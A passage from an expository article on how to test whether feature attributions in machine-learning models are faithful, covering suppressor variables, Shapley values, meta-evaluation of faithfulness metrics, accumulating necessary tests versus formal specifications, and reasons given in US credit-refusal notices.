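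Their simplest mathematical example has a target *Y* and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, where $X_2$ is independent of *Y* and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model returns $X_1 + X_2$, which is exactly *Y*. Suppose *Y* is 1 or −1 and $X_2$ is 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. If *Y* is 1 and $X_2$ is 3, then $X_1$ is −2 and the model correctly returns 1. Setting $X_2$ to 0 changes the output to −2, so a removal test assigns $X_2$ a score of 3, even though *Y* is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of $X_2$.

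| Attribution for this input | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | −2 | 3 |
| Shapley values, marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Because $X_1$ happens to equal its average of −2, the marginal Shapley values give all the credit to $X_2$, the feature that predicts nothing. Only Pattern, which measures how each feature varies with the model's output over the whole dataset, gives $X_2$ a score of zero.

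Haufe and colleagues propose a minimal requirement, the *statistical association property*. A feature may receive a non-zero score only if it has a statistical association with the target:

$$\phi_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

They consider this necessary, but not sufficient, for using attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change in the world.

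Most popular explainers assign importance to suppressors, which are features that have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor, both containing noise, with correlation *c*. If the two noises are equally strong, the best linear model gives the features weights in the ratio 1 to −*c*, so the suppressor gets some weight whenever the noises are correlated. For noise with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas for a simple version of pixel flipping give the informative feature an importance of 1.12 and the suppressor 0.39. An attribution that credited the suppressor would therefore pass a removal test, because the test credits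 it too, whether or not that is a mistake. Other methods that credit suppressors include gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, counterfactual explanations, and both marginal and conditional SHAP.

Simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gave similar results, including for the rule-based explainer Anchors. The paper also acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ greatly between fields. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions of Pattern work with non-linear models and single predictions, and have outperformed other methods in some non-linear benchmarks. They also cite a controlled study in which explainers favoured visually striking parts of an image even when those parts were unrelated to the target or had never appeared during training. This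 finding is consistent with what happened with the hospital tags.

### True to the model or true to the data

An obvious objection to Haufe and colleagues is that an attribution describes the model, and the model does use $X_2$. The inputs (−2, 3) and (−2, 1) both occur in the data and differ only in $X_2$, and the model returns 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The sensitivity axiom therefore requires an explainer to give $X_2$ some credit, but the association requirement forbids this, so no explainer can satisfy both.

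The requirement also works poorly for features that matter only in combination. In the language where the first two symbols must match, neither symbol alone reveals whether a string is valid if all symbols are equally common. Taken literally, the requirement would give both symbols a score of zero, even though together they determine whether the string is valid.

But whether the model "uses" $X_2$ depends on whether the question is about editing the input or changing the world. If $X_2$ had been 1 instead of 3 in the real world, $X_1$ would have been 0 instead of −2, and the model would still have returned 1. Changing $X_2$ changes the output only if someone edits its entry and leaves $X_1$ alone. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model's output is statistically independent of $X_2$.

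In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare marginal and conditional Shapley values, which they call interventional and observational, on two tasks. They argue that the right choice of Shapley value depends on the application.

For the first, they trained a model on real loans to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional ranking, which credited features the model used little or not at all. An applicant who wants a different decision from this lender needs an attribution that is true to the model.

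The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model tended to use one gene from each group of correlated genes and ignore the others. Here the conditional values found more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to genes the model ignored. A biologist deciding which genes to test next doesn't care which of several similar genes one model used.

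Chen and colleagues also see a use for the credit that conditional values give to features that aren't inputs to the model. Body mass index was not an input to their model for predicting deaths, but it received credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size. Conditional values might similarly reveal that a model depends indirectly on a forbidden characteristic left out of its inputs.

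However, being true to the data in this sense doesn't satisfy the association requirement. In the two-feature example, conditional Shapley values still give $X_2$ half the credit, because someone who already knows $X_1$ can work out the output once they learn $X_2$. Body mass index is the opposite case, since it can be associated with the target without being an input to the model.

An attribution can therefore violate the association requirement and still be faithful to the model's function. A leave-one-out score of 3 for $X_2$ correctly gives the change in the model's output when someone sets that entry to 0. But the violation shows that it would be wrong to infer from the score that $X_2$ carries information about *Y*, as doctors and scientists are likely to do unless warned.

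The function alone can't supply that warning. Suppose an employer's model adds 5 points to the test score of every female applicant. If the test underrates women by 5 points, the model is correcting an error, and if the test is fair, the model is favouring women. The function is the same in both cases, so gradients and fixed-baseline Shapley values are the same too. An auditor has to study the test to find out which case applies.

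## Whether the tests agree

Most explainability papers claim to test faithfulness, but few define what their explanations are meant to achieve. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56 per cent claimed to run faithfulness experiments, and 11 per cent claimed to define explainability or interpretability formally.

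A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed, so the 56 per cent includes bad tests as well as good ones. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so small a sample, the model's error rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, which makes the 11 per cent figure especially uncertain. Only 18 per cent of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, so the results may not hold for that topic.

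The team also asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked the explanations in a recent project. Participants could give more than one answer.

| How they checked | Share |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but expected the explanations to be correct | 14.7% |
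| Did not check, and were unsure | 8.8% |

Eight respondents (23.5 per cent) had either assumed that their explanations were faithful or not evaluated them at all. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. In the survey, "sanity checks" could mean any checks suited to the problem, not just randomization tests. The sample was small, about 70 per cent of it came from academia, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

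Most genomics studies use one explanation method and report only isolated successes, according to *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026). The paper compares methods on models that predict where transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, attach to DNA. The methods often contradicted one another on the same prediction, missed known binding patterns and failed to reflect the model's decision process. A missed pattern alone doesn't make an explanation unfaithful, since the model may not have used that pattern.

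Some quantitative measures of faithfulness can reverse one another's rankings even when every calculation is exact, so anyone who wants to use one has to choose between them. Several studies have therefore evaluated the measures themselves. Two measures may disagree because one is noisy or because they measure different things. To show that one is better, a study needs reference answers to compare them against, and those answers may also be wrong.

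### Noise

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their method from psychometrics, which studies how well psychological tests work. A personality test is unreliable if different raters get very different results with it. Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater and asked whether a faithfulness measure ranked the explainers in the same order on every image. They used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

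$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement that random rankings would produce. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable, which is a demanding standard. With only two explainers, if one ranks first on a share *p* of a large number of images, alpha is $(2p-1)^2$, so that explainer must rank first on about 90 per cent of the images for alpha to reach 0.65.

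The experiment used one network, 10,000 small photographs, four explainers and an edge detector. The highest alpha was 0.48, for pixel flipping that replaced pixels with the average colour. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, and to 0.13 when the test also used random colours instead of the average. With only two explainers, these values would mean that the same one won on about 85, 80 and 68 per cent of images. An average over thousands of images can therefore rank explainers quite steadily but still be a poor guide to which heatmap is best for a single image, such as a patient's scan.

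But a low alpha doesn't prove that the measure is noisy, because one explainer may really be better on frogs while another is better on ships. Human raters can assess the same person, whereas each image gives the explainers a different problem. To isolate noise, researchers have to measure again on essentially the same image.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested the measures themselves with a framework called MetaQuantus. They added noise to an image or to a network's weights and recomputed the explanations and their scores. When the noise is too small to change the predicted class, a good measure's results should hardly change. When it is large enough to change the prediction, the results should get clearly worse. MetaQuantus averages four such checks into a score between 0 and 1.

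On ImageNet, the researchers compared ten measures of explanation quality, two of them measures of faithfulness. Of the ten, pixel flipping scored highest, at 0.70, and faithfulness correlation lowest, at 0.48. After the researchers added slight noise, only about a third of the explainers kept their rank under faithfulness correlation, which is about what random shuffling would produce with three explainers. Under pixel flipping, about 71 per cent kept their rank.

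This strongly suggests that faithfulness correlation was very noisy in that experiment, but a good MetaQuantus score is weak evidence that a measure tracks faithfulness. Sparseness got 0.64 even though it measures only how concentrated an attribution's scores are and doesn't compare the attribution with the model. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid.

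The strong-noise checks can also penalize a measure that gives the right result. Suppose we change all the point values in the loan model and recompute the leave-one-out scores. The old and new scores each describe their own model exactly, so infidelity for single removals is zero before and after the change. MetaQuantus would penalize infidelity here because its check requires the measure to get worse.

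Another approach is to make the model easier to evaluate. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses Krippendorff's alpha and proposes changes to how the network is trained to make rankings more consistent. These training changes do not help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

### Measuring different things

In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, pixel flipping gave opposite rankings depending on which pixels were replaced first. When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, either gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did worst, and the best were the edge detector, which ignores the network, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. This second ranking was the same for both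 replacement colours, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers suggest two causes. An edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of a single colour, and painting over them with the average colour destroys little information. SHAP and gradient times input also give some pixels negative scores, and the reversed test removes the most negative pixels first. These explainers did worse than random in that test overall, but better than random on the images where the network was at most 80 per cent confident. The network was more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images.

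Measures can also conflict on a single sentence. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the example of the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency, which tests the prediction when only a few top-ranked words are kept, ranked the leave-one-out explanation first of four and LIME's last. A measure of how many top-ranked words must be deleted before the prediction changes ranked LIME's first and leave-one-out last. Both results could be correct, because the two measures test different things.

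Even a single measure can give different results depending on its settings. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three measures on five tabular datasets and found little agreement. One of the three was the prediction gap on important features, which adds noise to the top *k* features. They used it to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients on a model trained on a spam dataset. One baseline scored best when *k* was 11 or less, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41. The researchers note that no theory determines what *k* should be.

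According to Shanklin and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) recommend setting a measure's parameters to suit the task for graph networks, which make predictions about things such as molecules. Azzolin and colleagues also doubt that faithfulness is always "a sensible design goal" for these models. If a network makes some use of every atom in a molecule, the only perfectly faithful list of atoms is the whole molecule, and a chemist learns nothing from that.

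### Importance and direction inside a language model

An attribution score has a size and a sign, and a test can check either one. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested them separately on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity into 32,768 simpler components.

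The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, then used SHAP to score each feature's importance to the probe. Next, they strengthened each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how far this shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the scores and these shifts.

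| Scores | Size of the shift | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, non-linear probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

Only 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically significant. SHAP therefore did better than the linear probe's own weights at predicting which features had large effects, but worse at predicting the direction of those effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that the two properties need separate tests.

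At least for the linear probe, averaging is a simpler explanation for the direction result than a flaw in SHAP. These SHAP scores are averages over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average value in those sentences and its average value in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly due to chance and could easily be positive or negative. When it is negative, the score has the opposite sign from the weight. SHAP scores for individual sentences don't have this problem, and they did predict direction better than the averages, though only weakly.

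The experiment also uses SHAP to explain the probe but tests the scores on the language model. A probe may rely on a feature that is correlated with positive reviews but has no effect on the language model's next word. A high SHAP score for that feature would be faithful to the probe and still fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people who study internal features usually want to understand the language model. The low correlations therefore don't show that SHAP explains the probe badly.

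When SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were applied to the non-linear probe, their correlations with one another ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the measured size of the shift never exceeded 0.28. Agreement between explainers is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that affect the language model.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked an internal feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the rate fell to 52 per cent, close to guessing. Explainers did similarly poorly with missing watermarks in Zhou and colleagues' bird photographs.

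### Errors in the answer key

To find out which measure is best, a study needs pairs of explanations where it already knows which one is more faithful. Chan and colleagues paired each explanation from a standard method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, with a list of random scores, and assumed that the random list was less faithful. They define a measure's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it ranks the more faithful explanation higher:

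$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here *u* is more faithful than *v*, and $u \succ_F v$ means that measure *F* ranks *u* above *v*. The researchers used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

| Measure | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% |
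| Correlation of scores with single-word removals | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word flips the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The test that removes one word and checks whether the prediction changes did badly mainly because the prediction rarely changes. Both explanations being compared then get the same result, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five runs of the model per explanation. Monotonicity, which checks whether the model's confidence rises in step with the scores as words are returned to the text, needs an average of 87.

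If each pair has a probability of at most *ε* of being the wrong way round, the estimated diagnosticity is provably off by at most *ε*. The top measures are so close that even a small *ε* could change their order. For the CNN, comprehensiveness leads sufficiency by less than half a percentage point.

There is also reason to doubt that *ε* is small, since several popular explainers did no better than random choice in the remove-and-retrain experiments on images. The loan model shows how a correct list can score worse than random ones. Of the 24 possible orders for removing the four features, 20 get a higher AOPC than the leave-one-out list, two tie with it and two do worse. The diagnosticity of AOPC therefore depends heavily on which explainer supplies the "faithful" explanations. It would be only 8 per cent with leave-one-out, but 50 per cent with Shapley values.

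Later results were much less favourable to Chan and colleagues' recommended measures. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), normalized versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency had average diagnosticities of 0.394 and 0.349. New versions that take the sizes of the attribution scores into account reached 0.529 and 0.462. The two studies share only some datasets and normalize differently, so neither set of figures is a stable property of comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

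Barr and colleagues checked faithfulness measures more reliably by damaging correct explanations. They took the exact scores for a simple model and reassigned a growing share of the explanations to the wrong inputs. A good measure's score should worsen steadily as that share grows. Of the three measures they tested, only a removal test did this. It tracks the model's performance as features are disturbed in order of importance. The prediction gap on important features rose and fell. The third measure compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes other explainers produce, and it barely changed until half the explanations were assigned to the wrong inputs. It could also favour a bad explainer if most of the others were bad in the same way.

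A measure that passes this check can detect gross errors, but it may not be able to distinguish the better of two good explainers. For that purpose, Barr and colleagues used another key for their linear models, which multiplies each feature's value by its weight. Like gradient times input, this key is correct only if zero stands for the feature's absence.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) use transparent models, whose workings people can read directly. This settles what the model computes, but not which attribution is faithful to it. For the loan model, a study that used the Shapley values as its answer key would conclude that infidelity for single removals was a bad measure, because it gives the leave-one-out list a better score. Shanklin and colleagues quote the conclusion that some faithfulness measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Before accepting such a conclusion,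 a reader should check whether the measure and the answer key were about the same claim.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) checks tests of language models' written explanations by editing the model to establish which explanations are faithful. If a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it represents her as a singer, an explanation that gives her another occupation is unfaithful. Changing the stored occupation should therefore change which explanation is faithful. This is a better basis for judging the tests than assuming that an established method beats random scores, provided that the edit changed what the model relies on.

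### Optimizing a measure directly

If a measure gives every explanation a score, a computer can search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah call this property *solvability*. Hase and colleagues, for example, use local search to look for the words with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency score.

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output falls when the chosen words are deleted, so an exhaustive search for the highest score finds the three words whose deletion lowers the output most. That score is weak evidence of which words the model relies on in ordinary text, because the search would have found a high-scoring set whether or not comprehensiveness tracked that reliance. A test that the search did not optimize would be more informative.

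According to a brief description by Shanklin and colleagues, DeepFaith combines ten faithfulness measures in one framework and uses it to train an explainer. Using several measures makes it harder for the explainer to exploit a quirk in any one of them. But if the measures test different claims, the explanation that best balances them may be false under all of them.

We can see this in the loan model by adding two versions of infidelity, one for removing each feature alone and one for removing all four at once. The combined error is 16 for the leave-one-out list and 2 for the Shapley list. The list with the lowest possible error, about 0.94, gives credit history and utilization 3.06 points each, delinquency 2.06 and inquiries 1.56. But it gives delinquency too few points, since removing delinquency lowers this applicant's score by exactly 3 points, whatever happens to the other features.

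## Several necessary tests or one specification

No existing test can prove that an attribution is faithful, but many can show that one isn't. Some researchers therefore favour running several tests and rejecting any attribution that fails any of them. Others think researchers should first specify what an attribution is meant to represent, because otherwise they can't know which tests it has to pass.

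### The case for accumulating tests

Assayers could reject fake gold by its weight or its reaction to acid long before anyone knew that gold is the element with 79 protons. Faithfulness might work the same way. Suppose every faithful attribution must pass tests 1 to *n*. If *F* is the set of faithful attributions and $T_i$ is the set that pass test *i*, then

$$F \subseteq T_1 \cap T_2 \cap \dots \cap T_n$$

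An attribution that fails any necessary test is unfaithful. Adding another necessary test can rule out more unfaithful attributions but never a faithful one. Researchers can therefore use these tests without a complete definition of faithfulness.

In the loan model, supporters of leave-one-out and of Shapley values could agree on three tests for the rejected applicant's scores. The postcode must get zero, because the model doesn't use it. Delinquency and inquiries must get 3 and 2.5, because they add those amounts whatever values the other features have. Credit history and utilization must get equal scores, because they have identical roles in the model. Almost every possible list of scores fails at least one of these tests, including the absurd one that gave credit history 100 points.

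The lists that pass the first three tests all give credit history and utilization the same score, *a*, which could be 4 (leave-one-out), 2 (Shapley) or −50. A fourth test could settle *a*, but supporters of leave-one-out and Shapley would not agree on which test to use. Requiring the scores to add up to 9.5 leaves only the Shapley list, and requiring each score to match the effect of removing that feature alone leaves only the leave-one-out list. Adding tests that everyone accepts rules out nonsensical lists but does not settle the choice between these two methods.

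Several researchers make much of the argument for accumulation, but not all of it. Adebayo and colleagues offered their randomization tests as checks to run before using a method, not as proof that it works. Leavitt and Morcos called for falsifiable interpretability research in 2020. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that "no single test captures all aspects of faithfulness", and their checklist for authors asks for an experiment that could refute the main claim. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several diverse measures and reporting any disagreements between them. Srinivas (2026), one of Moshkovitz's co-authors, accepts in a personal commentary, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, that a good paper may miss some items on the checklist, but suggests that authors consider removing claims that aren't easily falsifiable.

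None of these works claims that passing enough tests makes an attribution faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the existing tests impose different requirements, so a method can pass some and fail others, which leaves its faithfulness in dispute.

### What passes and failures are worth

An illustrative calculation, with invented probabilities, shows how much evidence several passes could provide. Suppose an attribution is as likely to be faithful as not. A faithful attribution passes any given test with a probability of 0.95, and an unfaithful one with a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' rule,

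$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

| Results | Odds | Probability of being faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent passes | 1.9³ = 6.86 | 87% |
| Three fully correlated passes | 1.9 | 66% |
| One failure alone | 0.1 | 9% |
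| Three independent passes and one failure | 0.69 | 41% |

Fully correlated tests always give the same result, so the second and third passes add no evidence. A failure changes the probability that an attribution is faithful much more than a pass does, because under these assumptions unfaithful attributions often pass but faithful ones rarely fail. The probability also depends on how many attributions are faithful to begin with. If only one in ten were, three independent passes would raise it to just 43 per cent.

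The figure of 0.95 allows for sampling errors and strange inputs, which can make a faithful attribution fail. For a strictly necessary test, run without error, the figure would be 1, and one failure would reduce the probability that the attribution is faithful to zero. At 0.95 each, a faithful attribution passes 14 independent tests only 49 per cent of the time, so a rule that rejects any failure would reject more than half of the faithful attributions. Researchers can keep adding tests without risk of rejecting a faithful attribution only if the tests really are necessary.

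### Tests that conflict

Tests for gold can work together because they all concern one substance, but tests of faithfulness may not all concern one property. Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings of attributions. If a measure of faithfulness must give the more faithful of two attributions the better score, these three cannot all measure the same notion.

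Replacing rankings with pass marks removes the formal contradiction, but the result then depends largely on where the pass marks are set. For example, an attribution for the loan applicant might pass if its infidelity is at most 1 both for single removals and for removing all four features at once.

| Attribution | Single removals | All four at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | 0 | 16 | Fails |
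| Shapley: 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | 2 | 0 | Fails |
| Compromise: 3, 3, 2, 1.5 | 1 | 0 | Passes |

Both lists with a clear meaning fail. The list that passes subtracts 1 point from every leave-one-out score, so it understates the effect of resetting delinquency, which is exactly 3. If we also require scores of 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, no list passes.

If no attribution for the loan model passes every test, somebody has combined requirements that belong to different claims, and the model may still have a faithful attribution. A test can only be necessary for a stated claim, with a stated threshold, so researchers need at least part of a specification before they can start accumulating tests.

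### Counterexamples and degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object that refutation is too easy. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must diverge from that reasoning on some inputs. They therefore expect researchers to find counterexamples to every explainer, and consider it unproductive to keep collecting them. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". If they are right, the calculation should start from a probability of zero, and passing more tests could not raise it.

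But an explanation can leave out information and still be correct. Four scores omit a great deal about the loan model, yet the statement "resetting delinquency alone lowers the score by 3" is exactly true. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection is much stronger when someone claims that an explainer represents a model's whole reasoning process or works on every model.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers can call a method faithful enough to be useful. One way is to grade a method separately for each model and task, since it may work for film reviews but not for question answering. Another is to grade it for different regions of the input space, or even for single inputs. They leave the exact formulas to other researchers.

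Grading by region works well for the loan model. There are 16 kinds of applicant, depending on which of the four problems they have. For the 12 kinds that do not have both a short credit history and high utilization, leave-one-out and Shapley values are identical and exactly predict the effect of removing any group of features. A lender could rely on either method for these applicants and look more closely at the other four kinds.

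The rejected applicant has all four problems, so there are 15 groups of features we can remove. For each group, we can compare the fall in the score that an attribution predicts with the actual fall. The attribution's grade depends on how we measure the error.

| Grade over all 15 groups | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Groups predicted exactly | 11 | 7 |
| Average error, in points | 1.07 | 1.07 |
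| Largest error, in points | 4 | 2 |

Leave-one-out does better, equally well or worse, depending on the row. With grades, a useful method isn't rejected over one bad case, but someone still has to decide which errors matter.

### Correlated tests, selected tests and when to stop

The calculation gave 87 per cent for independent passes, but many popular tests are closely related. Comprehensiveness, pixel flipping and the deletion test all remove the top-ranked features. If they replace those features in the same way, an unusual model response to the replacement values can affect all three results. A pass is also uninformative when the attribution method guarantees it. SHAP values, for example, satisfy completeness by construction, so checking their total can reveal only a bug or an approximation error. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for such methods.

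A removal test, a randomization test and a known-answer test have less in common, so passing all three is better evidence. Even so, different tests can share a mistaken assumption with the explainer. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), an earlier version of their 2026 article on suppressor variables, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that removal tests, like most explainers, ignore how the data came about. Agreement between an explainer and a removal test therefore can't show that it is right to credit a suppressor.

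Haufe and colleagues also warn that developers can make their own method look especially faithful by choosing the right measure. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests and reports only three passes. An unfaithful attribution that passes each test half the time will pass at least three of the ten about 95 per cent of the time. If the attribution was initially as likely to be faithful as not, the three reported passes raise the probability that it is faithful to only about 51 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if the developer had run only three tests and all had passed. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the tests in advance and publishing every result.

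The argument for accumulation also doesn't establish how many tests are enough. In the illustrative calculation, it takes five independent passes to exceed 95 per cent. If unfaithful attributions passed each test with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would take 18. Researchers can estimate this probability by deliberately damaging attributions, but the estimate may not hold for the errors that real explainers produce.

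It is easier to decide when to stop testing if the claim is precise. Suppose a lender whose model uses 40 features claims that its attribution scores predict the effect of removing any group of features to within 1 point. There are about a trillion groups, and each provides a strictly necessary test. If the claim were false for more than 1 per cent of them, the scores would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing on 300 groups chosen at random. So 300 passes are good evidence that the claim holds for nearly all groups. But they are weak evidence about removing single features, because only 40 of the trillion groups contain just one feature. An applicant who wants to correct one entry needs tests of those 40.

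### Formalizing the problem first

Haufe and colleagues think that work on making explanations more faithful is premature while nobody has defined the problem the explanations should solve. An explainer such as LIME has no separate standard of correctness, they argue, because its algorithm serves as the definition of importance. They propose six steps:

1. Find out what information users and others affected by the model need in a particular case.
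2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and a precise problem.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data where the right explanation is known.
6. Improve it in other respects.

The loan applicant might need to find a single correction that would get the loan approved. If the lender refuses scores above 6, the formal problem is to find every feature that brings the score to 6 or below when only that feature is returned to its baseline. Once the question is this precise, the applicant can answer it without an attribution by running the model four times, once for each feature. Correcting credit history or utilization is enough, but correcting delinquency or inquiries isn't.

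Developers, patients, doctors and regulators would each need their own formal problem. This makes the programme slower than running a standard set of tests, but it prevents the common error of using a method suited to one question to answer another.

The programme is harder to follow when people don't yet know what they are looking for. Madsen and colleagues' 2024 call for a new paradigm gives two examples from an investigation of automated hiring. A hospital hiring people to enter patient data accepted only candidates with computer programming experience. Another employer's system rejected applicants for a clerk's job who didn't mention floor-buffing. Nobody would have written a formal requirement about floor-buffing in advance, but an exploratory attribution could help to find such a rule, and a more precise test could then confirm it.

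Formalization doesn't make necessary tests redundant. The statistical association requirement that Haufe and colleagues proposed is itself a necessary test, though only for stated uses of an attribution.

### A notice for a rejected applicant

Shanklin and colleagues would choose the specification based on how people will use the explanation. Their main example is the notice that US creditors must send after refusing credit. The duty to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements.

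The official interpretation of the rule requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but need not explain how or why any factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation does not prescribe one method of choosing reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply. A 2026 change to Regulation B kept the duty to send notices.

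Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, reasoning that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The notices should also help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors, such as several measures of credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, and uses Shapley values to divide it among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

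Shanklin and colleagues worked out which measure of faithfulness this procedure implicitly maximises. Imagine resetting random groups of factors to the reference applicant's values. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when the group contains more of the factors it names. With *m* factors in total, the probability of choosing a particular group *D* is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

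where |*D*| is the number of factors in the group. The groups must leave at least one factor out. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three has a probability of 1/11, and each pair has a probability of 1/22.

We can apply this measure to the loan applicant by treating each feature as a factor and using the applicant with no problems as the reference. The table gives the correlation between the fall in the score and the share of the notice's factors that we reset.

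| Notice | Groups weighted as above | Single factors only |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 0.69 | −0.96 |
| Credit history and utilization | 0.43 | 0.96 |

Of the six possible pairs, the notice naming delinquency and inquiries is the best under the Shapley weighting and the worst if only single resets count. The creditor, model and applicant are the same in both columns, so the weighting alone determines which notice looks faithful.

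The legal notice should explain why the creditor refused the application instead of approving it, which favours a reference applicant who just qualified. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score. This comparison also shows applicants where they fell short of the standard. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the approval boundary, but the researchers' illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

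The reference can change the notice completely. Suppose again that the lender approves scores of 6 or below.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Credit history | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delinquency, inquiries and short credit history | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

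The two borderline applicants have the same score and both qualify. Comparing the rejected applicant with one of them gives two reasons for the rejection, while comparing with the other gives only utilization. Requiring a comparison applicant close to the boundary therefore narrows the lender's options but still leaves a choice that affects the reasons given. Averaging over many borderline applicants would make the notice depend less on which one the lender picked.

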